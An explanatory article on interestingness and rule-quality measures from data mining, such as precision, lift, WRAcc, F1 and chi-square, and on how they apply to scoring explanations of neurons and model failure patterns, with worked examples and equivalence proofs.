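# Rule-quality measures from data mining and the scoring of model explanations

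## What is being scored when a rule or an explanation gets a number?

A rule-quality measure is a formula that assigns a number to a statement of the form "if this condition holds, that outcome is more likely". Data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records, produces thousands of such statements, too many for anyone to read, so a program has to rank them first. Since the early 1990s, data miners have devised dozens of formulas for this ranking, and surveys such as *Interestingness measures for data mining* (2006) review them.

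People who study neural networks now have much the same sorting problem. They use short explanations of what a part of a network responds to ("this neuron fires on pets") or when a whole model goes wrong ("the model fails on long tables"). A language model often writes these explanations, and some are good but many are not. Both quoted examples are rules in the data miner's sense, because each names a condition (a property that someone can check on any example) and a target (the outcome that the condition is meant to predict). The old formulas therefore apply to the new explanations, with the same known faults.

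### Three traditions

The most famous rules come from records of what shoppers bought, which retailers had begun to collect with bar-code scanners. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) showed how to search such records for association rules. In the paper's example, 90% of the transactions that include bread and butter also include milk. Bread and butter is the condition, milk is the target, and 90% is the rule's confidence. Each rule also has a support, which is the fraction of all transactions that contain every item in the rule, in this case bread, butter and milk. The program first finds every combination of items whose support exceeds a chosen minimum. It then tries each item of a combination as the target, with the rest as the condition, and keeps the rules with enough confidence.

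The shop gets a long list of rules to query, and any item can be the target. A manager can ask for every rule with Diet Coke as the target, to see what might boost its sales, or for every rule with bagels in the condition, to see which products might suffer if the store dropped bagels. Agrawal and colleagues justified requiring a minimum support on grounds of statistical significance and also on commercial grounds, since a pattern found in very few transactions may not be worth anybody's attention.

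Classification rules predict a target fixed in advance, such as whether a loan applicant will default. The aim is a set of rules that gives an answer for every new case. In the simplest arrangement, the set predicts "yes" if any of its rules applies to the case and "no" if none does. A single rule matters for what it adds to the set.

Subgroup discovery also fixes the target but doesn't aim to predict it. Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb (2009), in *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery*, take its definition from work by Klösgen and Wrobel in the 1990s. Given a population and a property of interest, the task is to find the groups that are as large as possible and in which the property has the most unusual distribution. They give the example of a manufacturer who wants to understand the circumstances in which machines break down and how to avoid them, not to forecast the next breakdown. Bach (2024),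 in *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, contrasts classification, which tries to characterise the whole dataset, with subgroup discovery, which concentrates on the examples inside the group and can leave the rest undescribed.

The difference shows up even in a tiny dataset. Kralj Novak and colleagues compare the output of two programs on an artificial survey of 14 people, nine of whom approve of some issue. The predictive program returned five rules that together assign an answer to everyone. One was that divorced people without children approve, which held for all three such people. The descriptive program, which evaluates each rule separately, left that rule out because it failed a statistical test. With nine of the 14 people approving overall, three approvals out of three could easily be luck. The descriptive program did keep "men disapprove",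 which the predictive program left out. Only four of the seven men disapprove, so the rule is a poor predictor, but those four are most of the five people who disapprove. The descriptive program also kept "single men disapprove", which is true of all three single men. Either of these rules about men might be useful to someone trying to understand the survey.

### The table behind the numbers

In all three traditions the arithmetic starts from the same four counts. Take a set of *N* examples, check the condition and the target on each, and sort the examples into a two-by-two table:

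| | Target present | Target absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition met | *a* | *b* | *a + b* |
| Condition not met | *c* | *d* | *c + d* |
| Total | *a + c* | *b + d* | *N* |

A rule covers the examples that meet its condition. Its coverage, or generality, is the share of all examples that it covers, (*a + b*)/*N*. Its precision is the share of covered examples that have the target, *a*/(*a + b*). Its recall is the share of all target examples that it covers, *a*/(*a + c*). The base rate is the share of all examples that have the target, (*a + c*)/*N*, which is the same for every rule about that target in a given dataset.

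A rule's precision means little without the base rate. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, start from the textbook definition of independence, under which two events are independent when the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. For a rule, this means that precision equals the base rate. If 90% of all baskets contained milk, a rule that predicts milk from bread and butter with 90% precision would carry no information about milk.

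Within one dataset the totals in the bottom row are fixed, so *a*, the number of target examples the rule covers, and *b*, the number of other examples it covers, determine the other two cells. Any score computed from the table therefore combines these two counts into one number. Formulas differ mainly in how many more non-target examples a rule can cover, for each additional target example, before its score falls.

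The terminology is inconsistent. Association-rule papers use "confidence" for what Hämäläinen and Webb call precision. Agrawal and colleagues define support as *a*/*N*, which is easy to confuse with coverage. Papers on contrast set mining and emerging pattern mining use "support" for a pattern's support within one group of examples, which is recall if that group is the set of target examples. Kralj Novak and colleagues published a dictionary of terms for these two fields and concluded that both were working on very similar tasks under different names.

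### From an explanation to a table

A neuron in an artificial network produces a number, its activation, for every input. To score the explanation "fires on pets", an evaluator must turn that number into a yes or no, and also needs a yes or no for whether each image contains a pet. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe how to get both in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. The evaluator records the neuron's activation on each image in a collection, then counts the neuron as active on the images with the highest activations, above some cutoff, and as inactive on the rest. Existing labels, human raters or another model determine which images contain a pet. This gives two columns of ones and zeros, one for the condition (a pet in the image) and one for the target (neuron active), from which the evaluator can calculate the four counts.

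Their illustration has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on only the first three. Four candidate explanations score as follows.

| Explanation | Images covered | Active among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 50% | 100% |

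If a neuron responds to pets, precision alone does not distinguish the explanation "pet" from "cat", and recall alone does not distinguish it from "animal". A very common way to check an explanation is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this procedure measures only recall, so "animal" would pass it perfectly.

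Their scheme covers 19 earlier evaluation methods, which differ in choices that are easy to overlook. An "example" may be a whole image, a single pixel or a token (a word or piece of a word), and the base rate can change with the unit. The cutoff for "active" also discards information about the strength of the activity. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) fits compact rules to 7,167 features inside a network trained on the course of people's diseases. Each feature is a pattern of internal activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has separated out. The rules predict whether a feature is active, but not how strongly. A good score means that the available conditions describe the feature's activity well, but it does not establish that the medical interpretation of the feature is correct.

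A rule can also use neuron values to predict a visual feature. In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), the condition is that two neurons stay below certain values, and the target is a feature visible in the image. In one example, 4,000 of 7,203 images have the feature. The rule covers 2,900 of those and 31 images without it, for a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 72.5%. If the rule is reversed so that the feature predicts the neuron values, precision becomes 72.5% and recall 98.9%. Comparing precision across papers therefore requires checking which side of the rule the neurons are on.

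Explanations of a model's failures translate even more directly, because both columns are usually yes/no from the start. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions, each asking for a renewal code hidden in a set of linked tables. For some questions one lookup led from a project to its code. For others the model had to go from project to vendor, from vendor to subsidiary and from subsidiary to code. The model got 58 questions wrong, with an error rate of 65% where the chain had three lookups and 7.5% where it had one. Those rates imply this table for the rule "fails when three lookups are needed":

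| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| One lookup | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 58 | 102 | 160 |

Coverage is 50%, precision 65%, recall 90% and the base rate 36%. Repantis and colleagues report the difference between the two error rates, 57.5 percentage points, and call it "lift", though most data miners use that word for a ratio. The rule is strong by any of these figures, as expected, because the experimenters introduced the difficulty on purpose. The table doesn't show why the model fails, but reading the answers gives some evidence. In several of the wrong ones, the model returned a vendor or subsidiary key from the middle of the chain, which is consistent with stopping early.

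People also have to act on failure rules. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) wanted patterns they could teach to users, so that users would know when not to use a language model. They score a pattern by its "coverage", the share of all errors that fall under it (recall, in the terms used above), and by its error ratio, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. An error ratio of 0.5 is a precision of one in three. They want both scores to be high, but high coverage alone is not enough, because a pattern such as "complex problem solving" might include many of the errors and still be useless as advice if it also includes too many correct answers. They leave the thresholds to be chosen for each application, since one wrong answer in four may be tolerable in casual use but alarming in medical diagnosis.

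Their results show why the base rate must be considered. With the cutoff at 0.5, every mathematics subject they examined in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, qualified as a failure pattern for the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, and together the subjects accounted for all of its mathematics errors. This is a fair warning about GPT-3.5-turbo and mathematics, but it doesn't distinguish one mathematics subject from another, since the model's error rate was above a third in all of them.

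### Four rules for one behaviour

In an invented example, an auditor has 10,000 transcripts of a model at work, and 200 of them show a harmful behaviour, so the base rate is 2%. A search has produced four candidate rules, each of which predicts the harmful behaviour from a condition that the auditor can check on any transcript.

| Rule | Transcripts covered | Harmful among them | Precision | Recall |
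|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1% |
| Narrow | 10 | 10 | 100% | 5% |
| Middle | 200 | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Broad | 1,500 | 180 | 12% | 90% |

The middle rule covers 120 harmful and 80 harmless transcripts and leaves out 80 harmful and 9,720 harmless ones. The broad rule covers 1,320 harmless transcripts and misses only 20 harmful ones.

These precisions depend on the mix of transcripts. If the auditor saves work by keeping all 200 harmful transcripts but only a random 200 of the 9,800 harmless ones, the broad rule's recall stays at 90%, but its precision rises from 12% to about 87% because it now covers only about 27 harmless transcripts. Such sampling is common. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a language model to write a rule of at most 20 words for a set of tokens, such as "starts with b". In a separate query that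 shows it only the rule, the model then picks out the held-out tokens that satisfy it. The held-out sample contains fixed numbers of tokens from inside and outside the set, and the paper acknowledges that this favours broad rules.

Which of the four rules is best depends on what the auditor needs. All four comfortably beat the base rate. The tiny and narrow rules tie for the highest precision, although the tiny rule rests on two transcripts and the narrow rule on ten. The broad rule has the highest recall, but whoever follows it up will read more than seven harmless transcripts for every harmful one. Many auditors would pick the middle rule, even though it ranks first on neither measure. An auditor who has to prove that the behaviour occurs may need only the tiny rule's two transcripts, while one who has to find nearly every case would reject that rule.

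## What do the common measures calculate, and how many of them really differ?

The top-ranked rule among the four depends on which formula the auditor uses. Weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc), for instance, ranks the broad rule first, while F1 ranks the middle rule first.

The table below gives twelve common measures in terms of the four counts in the two-by-two table. A rule covers *a* target examples and *b* others, and leaves out *c* target examples and *d* others.

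| Measure | Formula | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | *a*/(*a + b*) | 0 to 1 | Share of covered examples with the target |
| Recall | *a*/(*a + c*) | 0 to 1 | Share of target examples that the rule covers |
| Accuracy | (*a + d*)/*N* | 0 to 1 | Share of all examples on which condition and target agree |
| Lift | precision / base rate | 0 to 1/base rate | How many times more common the target is among covered examples than overall |
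| Leverage | *a*/*N* − coverage × base rate | −0.25 to 0.25 | Surplus of covered target examples over chance, as a share of all examples |
| WRAcc | coverage × (precision − base rate) | −0.25 to 0.25 | Gain in precision, weighted by the size of the rule |
| F1 | 2*a*/(2*a + b + c*) | 0 to 1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| IoU | *a*/(*a + b + c*) | 0 to 1 | Examples with both condition and target, divided by examples with at least one |
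| Correlation (phi) | (*ad − bc*)/√((*a + b*)(*c + d*)(*a + c*)(*b + d*)) | −1 to 1 | Pearson correlation between two columns of ones and zeros |
| Chi-square | sum over the four cells of (observed − expected)²/expected | 0 to *N* | Total departure of the table from independence |
| Conviction | (1 − base rate)/(1 − precision) | 1 − base rate, upwards without limit | How many times more often the rule would be wrong if it carried no information |
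| Laplace estimate | (*a* + 1)/(*a + b* + 2) | between 0 and 1 | Precision after adding one imaginary example of each kind |

### Observed and expected counts

Half of these measures compare the number of harmful transcripts a rule covers with the number expected by chance, given the base rate. For the middle rule, which covers 200 transcripts, the expected number is 4 and the actual number is 120. For the broad rule, 30 are expected and 180 are observed. The tiny rule has 0.04 expected and 2 observed, and the narrow rule has 0.2 expected and 10 observed.

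Lift divides the observed count by the expected one, which gives 50 for both small rules, 30 for the middle rule and 6 for the broad one. Leverage subtracts the expected count from the observed one and divides the result by the size of the dataset. The difference is 150 harmful transcripts for the broad rule, 116 for the middle rule, and about 2 and 10 for the two small rules, so leverage ranks the broad rule first. A rule that covers almost no transcripts can have a very high lift but not a high leverage.

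WRAcc is leverage written another way. Coverage times precision is *a*/*N*, so multiplying out the bracket in the WRAcc formula gives the leverage formula. WRAcc values look small because, on a given dataset, they can't exceed the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is 0.0196 for the auditor's transcripts. The broad rule's 0.015 is about three quarters of what a perfect rule would get.

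Conviction makes the same comparison for the examples on which the rule is wrong. By chance, 196 of the middle rule's 200 transcripts would be harmless, but only 80 are, so its conviction is 196/80, or 2.45. The broad rule would cover 1,470 harmless transcripts by chance but covers 1,320, so its conviction is 1.11. The tiny and narrow rules cover no harmless transcripts, so the formula divides by zero and their conviction is infinite.

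Chi-square uses all four cells. For the middle rule, the expected counts are 4, 196, 196 and 9,604, and the observed counts are 120, 80, 80 and 9,720. Each observed count differs from its expected count by 116, because the row and column totals are fixed. Dividing 116 squared by each expected count and adding the results gives 3,503. The first cell, where 4 harmful transcripts were expected and 120 were observed, contributes 3,364 of that.

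F1 and IoU use neither an expected count nor *d*, the number of non-target examples that the rule correctly leaves out. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The tiny rule has a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%, which gives an ordinary average of 50.5% but a harmonic mean of about 2%.

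Accuracy does include *d*, which outweighs the other counts when the target is rare. A rule that covers no transcripts still counts as correct on all 9,800 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 98%.

The Laplace estimate is a cautious version of precision that starts the count at one target example and one non-target example. The tiny rule then scores 3/4 and the narrow rule 11/12, which breaks the tie between them.

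| Measure | Tiny | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 60% | 12% |
| Lift | 50 | 50 | 30 | 6 |
| Conviction | infinite | infinite | 2.45 | 1.11 |
| Laplace estimate | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Recall | 1% | 5% | 60% | 90% |
| WRAcc (leverage) | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.0116 | 0.015 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| IoU | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Correlation | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
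| Chi-square | 98 | 490 | 3,503 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 98.02% | 98.10% | 98.40% | 86.60% |

The tiny and narrow rules tie for first on precision, lift and conviction, and the narrow rule alone ranks first on the Laplace estimate. The broad rule ranks first on recall and WRAcc. The middle rule ranks first on the other five measures, though its lead on accuracy is small. The three most accurate rules are all within half a percentage point of the accuracy of the rule that covers nothing.

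WRAcc and correlation rank the middle and broad rules in opposite order, although both are calculated from the same quantities. Correlation is WRAcc divided by √(coverage × (1 − coverage) × base rate × (1 − base rate)). The base rate is the same for every rule here, so the divisor varies only with coverage, and it increases until coverage reaches one half. The broad rule's WRAcc is 1.3 times the middle rule's, but its divisor is 2.6 times as large, so its correlation is about half the middle rule's.

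### Many names, fewer formulas

The twelve measures above are a small selection. *Selection and aggregation of interestingness measures*, a review of how users choose and combine them, reports more than 70 well-known measures and many others made by hand. Phan, Phan and colleagues (2016) collected 109 in *Classification of objective interestingness measures*.

They would have counted more measures if they had gone by name, because they found 21 groups of measures that have different names in different papers but the same formula. The group for correlation has five entries, including "linear correlation" and "new relevancy". The formula for leverage has also been called "Piatetsky-Shapiro", "Pearl", "Carnap" and "novelty". The list also contains a second, different formula known as leverage.

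Phan and colleagues then sorted the 109 formulas by six properties. One is whether the measure takes a fixed value when condition and target are independent, as lift (always 1) and WRAcc (always 0) do. They count 39 such measures. Another 12, including precision, take a fixed value when exactly half the covered examples have the target. A third property is whether the score stays the same when the dataset grows or shrinks with all counts multiplied by the same factor. It does for 92 measures but not for the other 17, which include chi-square and the Laplace estimate. The classification appears to misplace at least one measure, since it lists chi-square as having no fixed value at independence, where chi-square is always zero.

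Properties of this kind help a user interpret a score. A lift of 1 means "no better than chance" in any dataset, while a precision of 50% means that only if the base rate is also 50%. But someone choosing which of a thousand rules to read first needs only their order, and measures from different classes can produce the same order. The list of 109 has separate entries for lift and pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of lift. Taking the logarithm changes every score but leaves the order of the rules the same. Finding out how many measures really differ for ranking therefore requires comparing the orders they produce.

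### Rules as points on a plot

Fürnkranz and Flach (2005), in *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, compared the orders using a plot they call coverage space. Each rule is a point, with the number of non-target examples it covers, *b*, on the horizontal axis and the number of target examples it covers, *a*, on the vertical axis. For the auditor's data, the plot is 9,800 wide and 200 high. The tiny rule is at (0, 2), the narrow rule at (0, 10), the middle rule at (80, 120) and the broad rule at (1,320, 180). A perfect rule would be in the top left corner, at (0, 200). A rule that covers nothing is at the bottom left, and a rule that covers everything is at the top right. Dividing each axis by its length gives the ROC diagram, which is standard for comparing classifiers.

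For any measure, one can draw lines through the points that have equal scores, like the contour lines on a map. *On the Quest for Optimal Rule Learning Heuristics* (Janssen and Fürnkranz) gives the example of two rules with equal accuracy, one covering 25 target examples and 15 others, the other covering 35 and 25. They lie on the same line because *a − b* is 10 for both and, within one dataset, accuracy depends only on that difference. Accuracy's lines all run at 45 degrees. Recall's lines are horizontal, because recall doesn't depend on *b*. Precision's lines fan out from the bottom left corner, because precision depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. The vertical axis is one of these lines, so every rule that covers no harmless transcripts gets the same precision, however few harmful ones it covers.

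WRAcc's lines are parallel to one another, like accuracy's, but much flatter. They have the same slope as the diagonal that joins the rule covering nothing to the rule covering everything. On that diagonal, precision equals the base rate, so rules there are no better than chance.

The slope of a line determines how many extra non-target examples cancel out one extra target example. The next table gives these numbers for the auditor's rules, calculated from the formulas.

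| Measure | At the narrow rule | At the middle rule | At the broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation | 1 | 2.3 | 15 |
| F1 | 20 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| WRAcc | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Recall | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Under WRAcc, one more harmful transcript always makes up for 49 more harmless ones, because the dataset has 49 harmless transcripts for each harmful one. Under accuracy, it makes up for only one more harmless transcript. At the middle rule, the trade-off is almost the same under F1 and correlation, so an auditor making small changes to that rule would hardly notice which measure was in use. At the narrow rule, one more harmful transcript makes up for 20 more harmless ones under F1 but only one under correlation.

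The plot also shows the effect of filters. With a fixed target, the minimum support in association-rule mining removes every rule below a horizontal line, and the minimum confidence removes every rule below a line through the bottom left corner. The remaining rules lie in a region around the perfect rule. Fürnkranz and Flach point out that a single threshold on F1 has much the same effect, though the pair of thresholds keeps more rules near the point where its two lines cross. Requiring at least 50% precision and 50% recall leaves the auditor with only the middle rule, as does requiring an F1 of at least 0.5.

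### When two measures give the same order

Fürnkranz and Flach call two measures equivalent if they rank any set of rules in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. They include the reverse because some programs maximize the score and others minimize it. On the plot, equivalent measures have the same lines and differ only in the numbers on those lines.

Lift is precision divided by the base rate. Every rule about the same target in the same dataset has the same base rate, so lift ranks those rules exactly as precision does. An auditor who reports a lift of 30 instead of a precision of 60% only makes the figure easier to compare with chance.

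In *Interestingness Measures for Fixed Consequent Rules*, Hills, Davis and Bagnall (2012) extended this to at least twelve measures. They prove that, with one target and one dataset, lift, conviction, added value (precision minus the base rate) and nine others are all tied to precision. They call the measures "proportional" to precision, which is too strong for some of them. For example, the middle rule has five times the precision of the broad rule but only 2.2 times the conviction. Conviction still always rises with precision, which is enough for ranking. They list "satisfaction" and the "certainty factor" as separate measures, but Phan and colleagues put both in the same group, with a single formula. Another of the twelve, the Sebag-Schoenauer measure, is *a*/*b*, the error ratio Stringham and colleagues used to choose failure patterns for teaching, so their ratio also ranks patterns by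 precision.

WRAcc takes a few lines of algebra. Write *T* for the number of target examples, *a + c*, and *U* for the number of others, *b + d*, so that *N = T + U*. Then:

WRAcc = (*a + b*)/*N* × (*a*/(*a + b*) − *T*/*N*)

= (*aN* − (*a + b*)*T*)/*N*²

= (*aU − bT*)/*N*²

= (*TU*/*N*²) × (*a*/*T* − *b*/*U*)

The third line follows from replacing *N* with *T + U* and cancelling *aT*. In the last line, *a*/*T* is recall and *b*/*U* is the false-positive rate, the share of non-target examples that the rule covers. The factor in front is the same for every rule, so WRAcc ranks rules in the same order as recall minus the false-positive rate. This difference is 0.900 − 0.135 = 0.765 for the broad rule and 0.600 − 0.008 = 0.592 for the middle rule. The broad rule covers 1,240 more harmless transcripts than the middle rule, but these lower its score only slightly because the false-positive rate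 divides them by 9,800.

F1 and IoU are also equivalent. Turning both formulas upside down gives:

1/IoU = 1 + (*b + c*)/*a*

1/F1 = 1 + (*b + c*)/(2*a*)

Both right-hand sides depend only on (*b + c*)/*a*, the number of mistakes per target example covered, and both scores rise when it falls. Since F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), anyone can convert one score into the other without going back to the data. The middle rule's IoU of 0.43 becomes an F1 of 0.60. If one paper scores explanations of a neuron by IoU and another scores them by F1, the two measures give the same ranking, although the F1 figures will look better.

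Fürnkranz and Flach get the same result from the plot. Since *a + b + c* equals *T + b*, IoU is *a*/(*T + b*). Lines of equal IoU therefore fan out as lines of equal precision do, but from a point *T* examples to the left of the corner. This shift explains much of the difference in behaviour between the two measures. The tiny and narrow rules lie on one line from the corner but not from a point 200 examples to its left, so their IoU scores differ.

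Fürnkranz and Flach prove that chi-square equals *N* times the squared correlation. For the middle rule, 10,000 × 0.592² is about 3,503. Squaring removes the sign, so a rule whose transcripts are harmful less often than average can have a high chi-square and still be useless to an auditor looking for harm. The factor *N* makes chi-square grow with the dataset. Doubling every count in the table would double chi-square to about 7,005 but leave the correlation at 0.59. Among rules that all do better than chance on one dataset, the two measures produce the same order.

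### Two basic types

Fürnkranz and Flach conclude from results like these that most of the commonly used measures are equivalent to one of two prototypes, precision or a cost-weighted difference, *a − wb*. Here *w* is the number of covered target examples needed to offset one covered non-target example. Recall has *w* = 0, accuracy has *w* = 1, and WRAcc has *w* = *T*/*U*, which is 1/49 for the auditor.

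The second type makes the choice among the four rules easy to work out. Going from the middle rule to the broad one adds 60 harmful transcripts and 1,240 harmless ones, or nearly 21 harmless for each harmful. The broad rule is best for an auditor willing to read more than that many harmless transcripts to find one more harmful one. Going from the narrow rule to the middle one adds 110 harmful and 80 harmless transcripts, so the narrow rule is best only if avoiding a harmless transcript matters more than 1.375 times as much as finding a harmful one. Between those limits the middle rule is best. The tiny rule is never best, since the narrow rule covers more harmful transcripts and no more harmless ones.

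If the auditor knows the costs, or is willing to assume them, the weighted difference identifies the best single rule. Fürnkranz and Flach interpret precision as a strategy for when the costs are unknown. A program that adds rules to a set one at a time traces a path across the plot from the bottom left corner, and choosing the most precise rule at each step makes the path climb as steeply as possible.

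The claim that most measures reduce to two types needs some qualifications, most of which the paper itself makes. The tiny and narrow rules show that the Laplace estimate isn't equivalent to precision, though it looks like a trivial change to it. Its lines fan out from a point one step left of the corner and one step below it. F1's lines also fan out from a shifted point, but the shift is larger. Both measures belong to a family of formulas with an adjustable tradeoff that runs from one prototype to the other. Correlation has curved lines and fits neither type.

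The paper's abstract also lists entropy and the Gini index among the equivalent measures. Entropy here measures how mixed the covered examples are, from 0 bits if they are all of one kind to 1 bit if they are half and half, and a search that uses it looks for low values. Lower entropy means higher precision when more than half the covered examples have the target, but lower precision when fewer than half do. The middle rule's transcripts are 60% harmful, for an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the broad rule's are 12% harmful, for an entropy of 0.53 bits. Entropy therefore ranks the broad rule higher, because its transcripts are mostly harmless. This made sense in the original version of the rule learner CN2, which gave each rule whatever label most of its examples had, but it would be a mistake for an auditor with a fixed and rare target. The Gini index of the covered examples orders rules just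 as entropy does. The Gini criterion for splitting a decision tree also takes into account the examples outside the rule, and is equivalent to chi-square.

In an earlier version of the analysis, *An Analysis of Rule Evaluation Metrics* (2003), Fürnkranz and Flach put all the commonly used measures into the two types, including the information gain used by a program called Foil. Foil's gain scores the effect of adding a condition to a rule by multiplying *a* by the increase in the base-2 logarithm of precision. The contour lines looked straight and parallel wherever the new condition improved the rule, so Fürnkranz and Flach conjectured that the measure was equivalent to a cost-weighted difference there. They withdrew this in the 2005 paper because the lines bend slightly and grow steeper with distance from the starting rule, which makes the weighted difference only a first approximation.

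The auditor's rules show that the gap can matter. If the search starts from a rule that covers everything, with a precision of 2%, Foil's gain is *a* times the logarithm of lift, which is 589 for the middle rule and 465 for the broad one. The approximation is *a* minus its expected count, or WRAcc multiplied by 10,000, which is 116 for the middle rule and 150 for the broad one. The two measures therefore rank these rules in opposite order, although they almost matched on the plot.

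The twelve measures in the first table rank rules in seven different orders. Precision, lift and conviction all give the same order, so citing a rule's high lift and high conviction adds no evidence beyond its high precision. WRAcc and leverage share a second order, F1 and IoU share a third, and correlation and chi-square share a fourth as long as the rules do better than chance. Recall, accuracy and the Laplace estimate each give an order of their own.

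### Where the equivalences stop

The proofs assume one target and one dataset. The first assumption fails for association rules, where any item can be the target, and for studies of many neurons. Suppose one neuron is active on 40% of images and its explanation has a precision of 80%, while another is active on 1% and its explanation has a precision of 30%. Precision ranks the first explanation higher, but lift ranks the second higher, at 30 against 2. Researchers therefore have to choose between precision and lift when comparing how well different neurons are explained, but not when comparing explanations of a single neuron.

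Averaging also breaks the equivalences. Suppose one method of writing explanations gets an IoU of 1 on one neuron and 0 on another, and a second method gets 0.45 on both. The first method has the higher average IoU, 0.50 to 0.45. But the second has the higher average F1, 0.62 to 0.50, because an IoU of 0.45 converts to an F1 of 0.62, while 1 and 0 stay the same. On each neuron, the same method scores higher under both measures. The averages rank the methods differently because F1 stretches the lower part of the IoU scale and compresses the upper part, which changes averages but not the order of individual scores.

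Depending on the data, measures that fail the test of equivalence may still agree on nearly all the rules that a particular search finds. *A Graph-based Clustering Approach to Evaluate Interestingness Measures* describes a tool that checks this by correlating the scores that different measures give to the same rules and graphing which measures cluster together. The paper uses the tool to compare 36 measures on two datasets chosen to be opposites, on the grounds that a measure's usefulness depends on the structure of the data as well as on the user's goals. F1 and correlation put the auditor's four rules in the same order, but they would disagree if the narrow rule were replaced with one that covers 20 harmful transcripts and no harmless ones. The new rule's correlation of 0.31 would be above the broad rule's 0.30, while its F1 of 0.18 would still be below the broad rule's 0.21.

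## How much precision should be given up for generality?

The broad rule has higher recall than the middle rule but much lower precision. WRAcc and F1 rank the two in opposite order because they use different fixed trade-offs between precision and generality. Several families of measures have a parameter that lets the user adjust this trade-off.

### Measures with an adjustable setting

The simplest measure is the linear cost measure, *ca* − (1 − *c*)*b*, with *c* between 0 and 1. It rescales the cost-weighted difference from the previous section. It counts only the covered non-target examples at *c* = 0 and only the covered target examples at *c* = 1, where it ranks rules by recall.

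The relative cost measure uses rates instead of counts: *r* × recall − (1 − *r*) × false-positive rate. At *r* = 1/2, it ranks rules in the same order as WRAcc. Within one dataset, every setting of *c* has a matching setting of *r*. The match doesn't carry over to other datasets, because only a fixed *r* adjusts to the base rate.

F-beta extends F1 with a parameter β:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

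The F_β measure equals precision at β = 0 and F1 at β = 1, and it approaches recall as β grows. If *T* is the number of target examples, the formula simplifies to (1 + β²)*a*/(*a + b* + β²*T*).

*Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (Gamberger and Lavrač, 2002) scores rules by *a*/(*b* + *g*), where the user chooses *g*. The larger *g* is, the less each non-target example covered by a rule lowers its score. Fürnkranz and Flach proved that this formula ranks rules exactly as *a*/(*a* + *b* + *g*) does, so it gives the same ranking as F-beta when *g* = β²*T*.

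Gamberger and Lavrač also considered the linear cost measure, which they found easier to interpret. They preferred their own formula, *a*/(*b + g*), because a program builds a rule by adding one condition at a time and so has to choose among half-built rules as well as finished ones. Adding a condition can only remove examples, so a rule that covers few examples can't later cover many. When false positives are penalised heavily, the linear measure favours half-built rules that cover few examples of any kind, while *a*/(*b + g*) retains more of the general ones. In their heart disease data, the rules without false positives found with *a*/(*b + g*) covered about twice as many patients as those found with the linear measure.

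The *m*-estimate is a more flexible version of the Laplace estimate. It adds *m* imaginary examples to those the rule covers, with the same share of targets as the whole dataset, and then calculates precision:

*m*-estimate = (*a* + *m* × base rate)/(*a + b + m*)

Subtracting the base rate makes the formula easier to read without changing the order of the rules. The result is the surplus of target examples over the expected number, divided by the number of covered examples plus *m*. When *m* = 0, this ranks rules by precision. When *m* is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every rule, so the formula ranks rules by their surplus, as WRAcc does.

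The Klösgen family also connects precision to WRAcc. Its formula is coverage raised to the power ω, multiplied by the difference between precision and the base rate. Setting ω to 0 ranks rules by precision, and setting it to 1 gives WRAcc. Higher values move the ranking toward coverage alone.

Wrobel suggested ω = 2 for subgroup discovery in 1997, but values above 1 can, oddly, raise a rule's score when it covers more false positives. Suppose the auditor loosens the middle rule so that it covers another 100 harmless transcripts and no more harmful ones. Its precision falls from 60% to 40%, but its score at ω = 2 rises by 47% because the gain in squared coverage outweighs the loss of precision. At ω = 2, extra false positives raise the score of any rule whose precision is more than twice the base rate.

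### Where the winner changes

For each family, the next table gives the settings at which each of the auditor's rules ranks first. The tiny rule never ranks first alone.

| Measure | Narrow rule first | Middle rule first | Broad rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost, *c* | below 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.954 | above 0.954 |
| Relative cost, *r* | below 0.015 | 0.015 to 0.297 | above 0.297 |
| F-beta, β | below 0.19 | 0.19 to 3.46 | above 3.46 |
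| *a*/(*b + g*), *g* | below 7.3 | 7.3 to 2,400 | above 2,400 |
| *m*-estimate, *m* | below 7.5 | 7.5 to 4,235 | above 4,235 |
| Klösgen, ω | below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.87 | above 0.87 |

Of these measures, only the linear cost measure has a setting with a direct practical meaning. A *c* of 0.954 means that missing a harmful transcript counts as much as about 21 false alarms. It is much harder to say why an auditor should choose an ω of 0.8 rather than 0.9, although 0.8 ranks the middle rule first and 0.9 ranks the broad one first.

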